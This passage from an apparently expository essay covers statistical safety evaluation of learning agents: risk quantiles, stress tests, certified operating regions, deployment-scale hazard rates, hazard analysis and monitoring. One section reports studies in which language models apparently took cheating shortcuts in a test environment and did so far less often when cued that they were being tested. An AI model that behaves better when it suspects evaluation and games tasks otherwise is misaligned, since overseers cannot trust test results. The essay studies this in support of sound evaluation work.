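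$$F_{\text{use}}(x) = \sum_c q_c F_c(x)$$

For the new building, $F_{\text{use}}(-60) = 0.12 \times 0.5 = 0.06$. Averaging the VaRs instead would repeat the mistake of averaging them over training seeds. Plotting a separate curve for each condition also makes the problem easier to see, since half of the wet-floor curve lies at −60.

Often nobody knows the new shares. It may still be possible to say that no kind of episode will become more than $k$ times as common as it was in the test. Then $F_{\text{use}}(x)$ is at most $k F_{\text{test}}(x)$, so

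$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\text{use}) \ge \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha/k}(\text{test})$$

In the example $k$ is 6, so the 5% VaR in the new building cannot be lower than the 0.83% VaR in the test, which is −60. This is a good reason to extend the curve to quantile levels well below the one of interest.

CVaR has a similar interpretation. Akella and colleagues give a theorem that every coherent risk measure is the worst mean over some set of distributions. For CVaR at level α, the set contains every distribution in which no kind of episode is more than 1/α times as likely as in the test. The robot's CVaR at α = 1/6 in the test building is 62.2, which equals its mean return in the new building.

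Neither bound covers a condition that the test left out, because no finite $k$ would be large enough. Akella and colleagues describe this problem for rescue robots, whose designers often base safety margins on past experiments that may not represent a real disaster.

### Stress tests and certified regions

The usual reply is to test the agent under a range of deliberately unfavourable conditions. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) do this in *CORE-RL* for a client who buys a trained policy and can only send it observations and receive actions. They tested simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium with noisy observations and actions. For a simulated car, they also changed the mass, friction and layout, and delayed the actions. They ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and condition.

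An episode fails if the robot does not complete its task or if its cost exceeds 100. For each condition, GS and colleagues calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability, corrected for the number of conditions so that all the limits in one experiment hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. The conditions with a limit of 5% or less form the certified operating region.

They report no quantiles, but the share of episodes with a cost above 100 gives one point on the cost's quantile curve. The table shows the results on a navigation task when they added random noise, scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, to the observations of a policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian.

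| Result | No noise | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| Mean cost | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| Episodes that miss the goal | 0.8% | 18.2% |
| Episodes with a cost above 100 | 2.1% | 8.2% |

The mean cost fell by about a tenth while the share of episodes over the budget almost quadrupled. An operator who tracked only the mean cost would have seen an improvement, even though the 5% VaR of the cost rose from below 100 to above 100. The drop in mean return would at least have warned the operator in this case. For a policy trained with ordinary PPO, task success would have given almost no warning. With the same noise, that policy still reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, but the share over budget rose from 10.6% to 24.7%.

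A stress test covers only the disturbances the evaluator chose. GS and colleagues also tried a bounded disturbance they call adversarial, at settings up to 0.06. The PPO policy's share of episodes over budget stayed at about 11%, so an evaluator who had run only this test would have thought the policy robust. The settings for the two kinds of noise are probably not on a common scale. A disturbance can even seem to make a policy safer. When GS and colleagues delayed the car's actions by five steps, the PPO policy went over budget in 12.4% of episodes instead of 19.5%.

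The edge of a certified region depends partly on luck. The car's TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed certification without noise, with an upper limit of 5.1% on its failure rate, but passed with 5% or 10% action noise, with limits of 4.9% and 4.8%. The measured rates were 4.6%, 4.4% and 4.4%, and chance could explain the difference. With randomized mass and friction, the policy passed at one intermediate setting but failed at both milder and harsher ones. A buyer would do well to ignore isolated passes like these.

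The region also depends on the cost budget. On the navigation task with the bounded disturbance, the upper limit on the failure probability averaged 3.3% across nine settings when the budget was 100, and 47.5% when it was 25, the mean-cost limit used in training.

CORE-RL's other certificates concern the mean return and the mean cost. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin from the measured mean:

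$$\mu \ge \hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. On the navigation task, the measured mean was 21.7 and the certified lower limit was −278, so this certificate is nearly useless. The 300-point margin implies that GS and colleagues allowed for returns spread over about 20,000 points. The limit applies only to the mean, and single episodes can score far less, although they describe it as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

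### From one episode to a year of use

The formula for a clean test record also applies to use. If $n$ independent episodes each have hazard probability $p$, the chance of at least one hazard is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

A hazard that occurs in one episode in 1,000 is too rare to affect the 1% VaR, but it has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 episodes.

Reversing the calculation shows how far down the curve has to go. If the owner accepts a chance $R$ of any hazard over $n$ episodes, the hazard probability can be at most

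$$p = 1 - (1-R)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the fleet has 50 robots and each crosses the room 20 times a day, which makes 365,000 crossings a year. If the probability of a fall on each crossing is just under 1%, a curve that stops at α = 0.01 would show no falls, but the fleet would have almost 3,650 of them a year.

| What the owner tolerates in a year | Highest hazard probability per crossing | Test episodes without a fall, for 95% confidence |
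|---|---|---|
| 10 falls on average | 1 in 36,500 | 110,000 |
| 1 fall on average | 1 in 365,000 | 1.1 million |
| A 5% chance of any fall | 1 in 7.1 million | 21 million |

The evaluator should set this level before testing, based on the size of the deployment and the harm a fall would do. Levels such as 5% and 1% are conventions, suitable only if the owner could accept a hazard that often.

Hazard probabilities often differ between episodes. Jones and colleagues replace the formula with

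$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for episode $i$ (in their case, one query to a language model). If ten episodes in 1,000 each have a 10% chance of a hazard and the rest have none, the average is still 1 in 1,000 and the total risk is 65% instead of 63%. The difference is larger if the risk is more concentrated. For example, if one episode in the 1,000 is certain to contain the hazard, the total risk is 100%.

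#### The length of an episode

A hazard probability per episode means little without the length of the episode. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in each second. Its chance of falling is 0.6% in a ten-minute episode and 0.06% in a one-minute episode. At α = 0.001, the falls appear in the quantile curve only for the ten-minute episodes. The risk over a ten-hour day is 30% for both episode lengths, because the day holds ten times as many one-minute episodes.

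An evaluator can therefore make a curve look better by shortening the episodes. Stating the hazard rate per hour of operation removes this effect if the risk per second is constant, but it may not be. If a robot's position estimate drifts and the error becomes dangerous after eight minutes, one-minute episodes will never include the resulting falls.

#### Failures with a common cause

Robots that share a building and a software version may fail together. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day. Cleaners polish the floor on one day in 100, and on those days each crossing has a 10% chance of a fall. On other days no robot falls. Averaged over all days, the chance of a fall is 1 in 1,000 per crossing, so the quantile curve for single crossings, pooled over many days, is the same as if falls were independent.

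| | Independent falls | Falls caused by polish |
|---|---|---|
| Average falls per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one fall | 63% | 1% |
| Average falls on such a day | 1.6 | 100 |

When falls share a common cause, bad days are rarer but much worse. If an emergency team can handle three falls a day, the owner can tell very little from the average about whether the team is large enough. A curve of the fleet's total falls per day would show whether the falls are concentrated on a few bad days.

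The chance of at least one hazard in $n$ episodes is at most $np$, whether or not the episodes are independent. An owner who accepts a 5% chance of any fall in a year of 365,000 episodes can therefore require a hazard probability of at most 1 in 7.3 million per episode. Assuming independence relaxes this only slightly, to 1 in 7.1 million.

Dependence does more damage to the test itself. Suppose the evaluator runs all 10,000 test crossings in the real building on a single day. There is a 99% chance that the floor is unpolished and nobody sees a fall. The evaluator would then conclude from the 3/N rule that the hazard probability is at most 0.03%, which is less than a third of its true value. Because all the crossings share one day's floor, they amount to a single observation of this cause. To have a 95% chance of including a polished floor, the evaluator would need to test on 299 days, however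 many crossings the robots make each day.

GS and colleagues avoid this problem in simulation by drawing a fresh start state and fresh noise for every episode. This makes their confidence limits valid for the simulator, where episodes have no common causes unless someone programs them in.

### When the agent changes after the test

If an agent keeps learning after deployment, each update changes its policy, and the quantile curve still describes the old one. The developer can freeze the deployed policy, collect new experience, and release an update only after evaluating the new policy in full.

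A frozen network can also behave differently if the software or hardware around it changes. A cheaper sensor could add the kind of noise that quadrupled the share of costly episodes in CORE-RL. If a client reaches the policy through a vendor's server, the vendor could also replace the policy after certification without the client noticing. The client can check for changes by storing some test observations with the policy's outputs and resending those observations from time to time. If the policy is deterministic, a different output shows that the policy or the system around it has changed, but the check can miss changes that affect only other observations.

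Language-model agents can break the premise even when the software is unchanged, because they may recognise a test and act differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's system card. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model's suspicion of a test had affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

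*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one such estimate from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In one environment designed to tempt the model to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post calls these results very tentative.

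If a shortcut gave the lowest possible score, the VaR at α = 0.10 would reveal Fable 5.2's shortcuts in runs without the extra line but not in runs with it. An evaluator can run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and plot the two curves separately. If the curves agree, that is some reassurance, but a model may also respond to signs the evaluator failed to remove.

### Listing the hazards before choosing a score

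Separate curves and stress tests help only with conditions and hazards that somebody has thought of. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that begins before anyone chooses a score. It adapts engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of component failures.

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a destroyed drone.
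2. List the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
3. Write a constraint that would prevent each hazard.
4. Divide the mission into phases.
5. For each phase, list the ways in which the agent's actions could be unsafe: missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too weak or brief.
6. Test each phase under disturbances to find out when and why those actions occur.
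7. Set limits on where the agent may operate, or retrain it and repeat the analysis from step 4.

Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. One hazard is coming too close to an obstacle, and the corresponding constraint is that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres away. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone had to fly past a tree to a target on the other side. They recorded its success rate in increasing wind, with 20 episodes in the main conditions.

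| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Even in still air, the drone violated the minimum distance to the tree, although it always reached its target. The violation would have appeared in a curve of the drone's closest distance to the tree, but not in a curve of task success, which would have been perfect at every quantile. An evaluator who lists the hazards first knows to record that distance.

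Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s, but their results do not support this. The drone violated their first safety constraint in the easiest condition. Also, 20 successes in 20 episodes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and 19 successes with a rate of up to 22%.

As a remedy, they added training in progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The new policy needs a new evaluation, which they leave to a later paper. They also acknowledge that the method can't guarantee a complete list of the ways a loss might occur, and that a simulator may not reproduce all of them.

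### Monitoring in use

An operator can check during use whether the drone is within the operating limits from a hazard analysis. For example, the drone can be kept on the ground when the wind exceeds 4.5 m/s, without waiting for an accident. Another of Senczyszyn and colleagues' constraints requires the system to detect when the drone is too close to an obstacle and to act before a collision. They suggest adjusting the limits automatically during operation, but have not yet built this.

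Counting hazards while the agent is in use also tests the original claim. Suppose the stairwell fleet is certified for at most 1 fall in 36,500 crossings. If the certificate were correct, the chance of two or more independent falls in the first two days (2,000 crossings) would be about 1 in 700. Two falls in that time would therefore be strong evidence that one of the certificate's premises had failed, but would not identify which one.

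Waiting for falls is a poor plan if even one is unacceptable. Near misses give an earlier warning. If the robots came within 10 centimetres of the edge in 1% of test crossings, the fleet should do so about ten times a day, and 30 times in one day would be a reason to stop the robots before any fell. This warning fails for hazards that come without near misses and for causes that affect the whole fleet at once. If a software update could introduce such a cause, the operator can install it on one robot first, so that a fault affects 20 crossings a day instead of 1,000.
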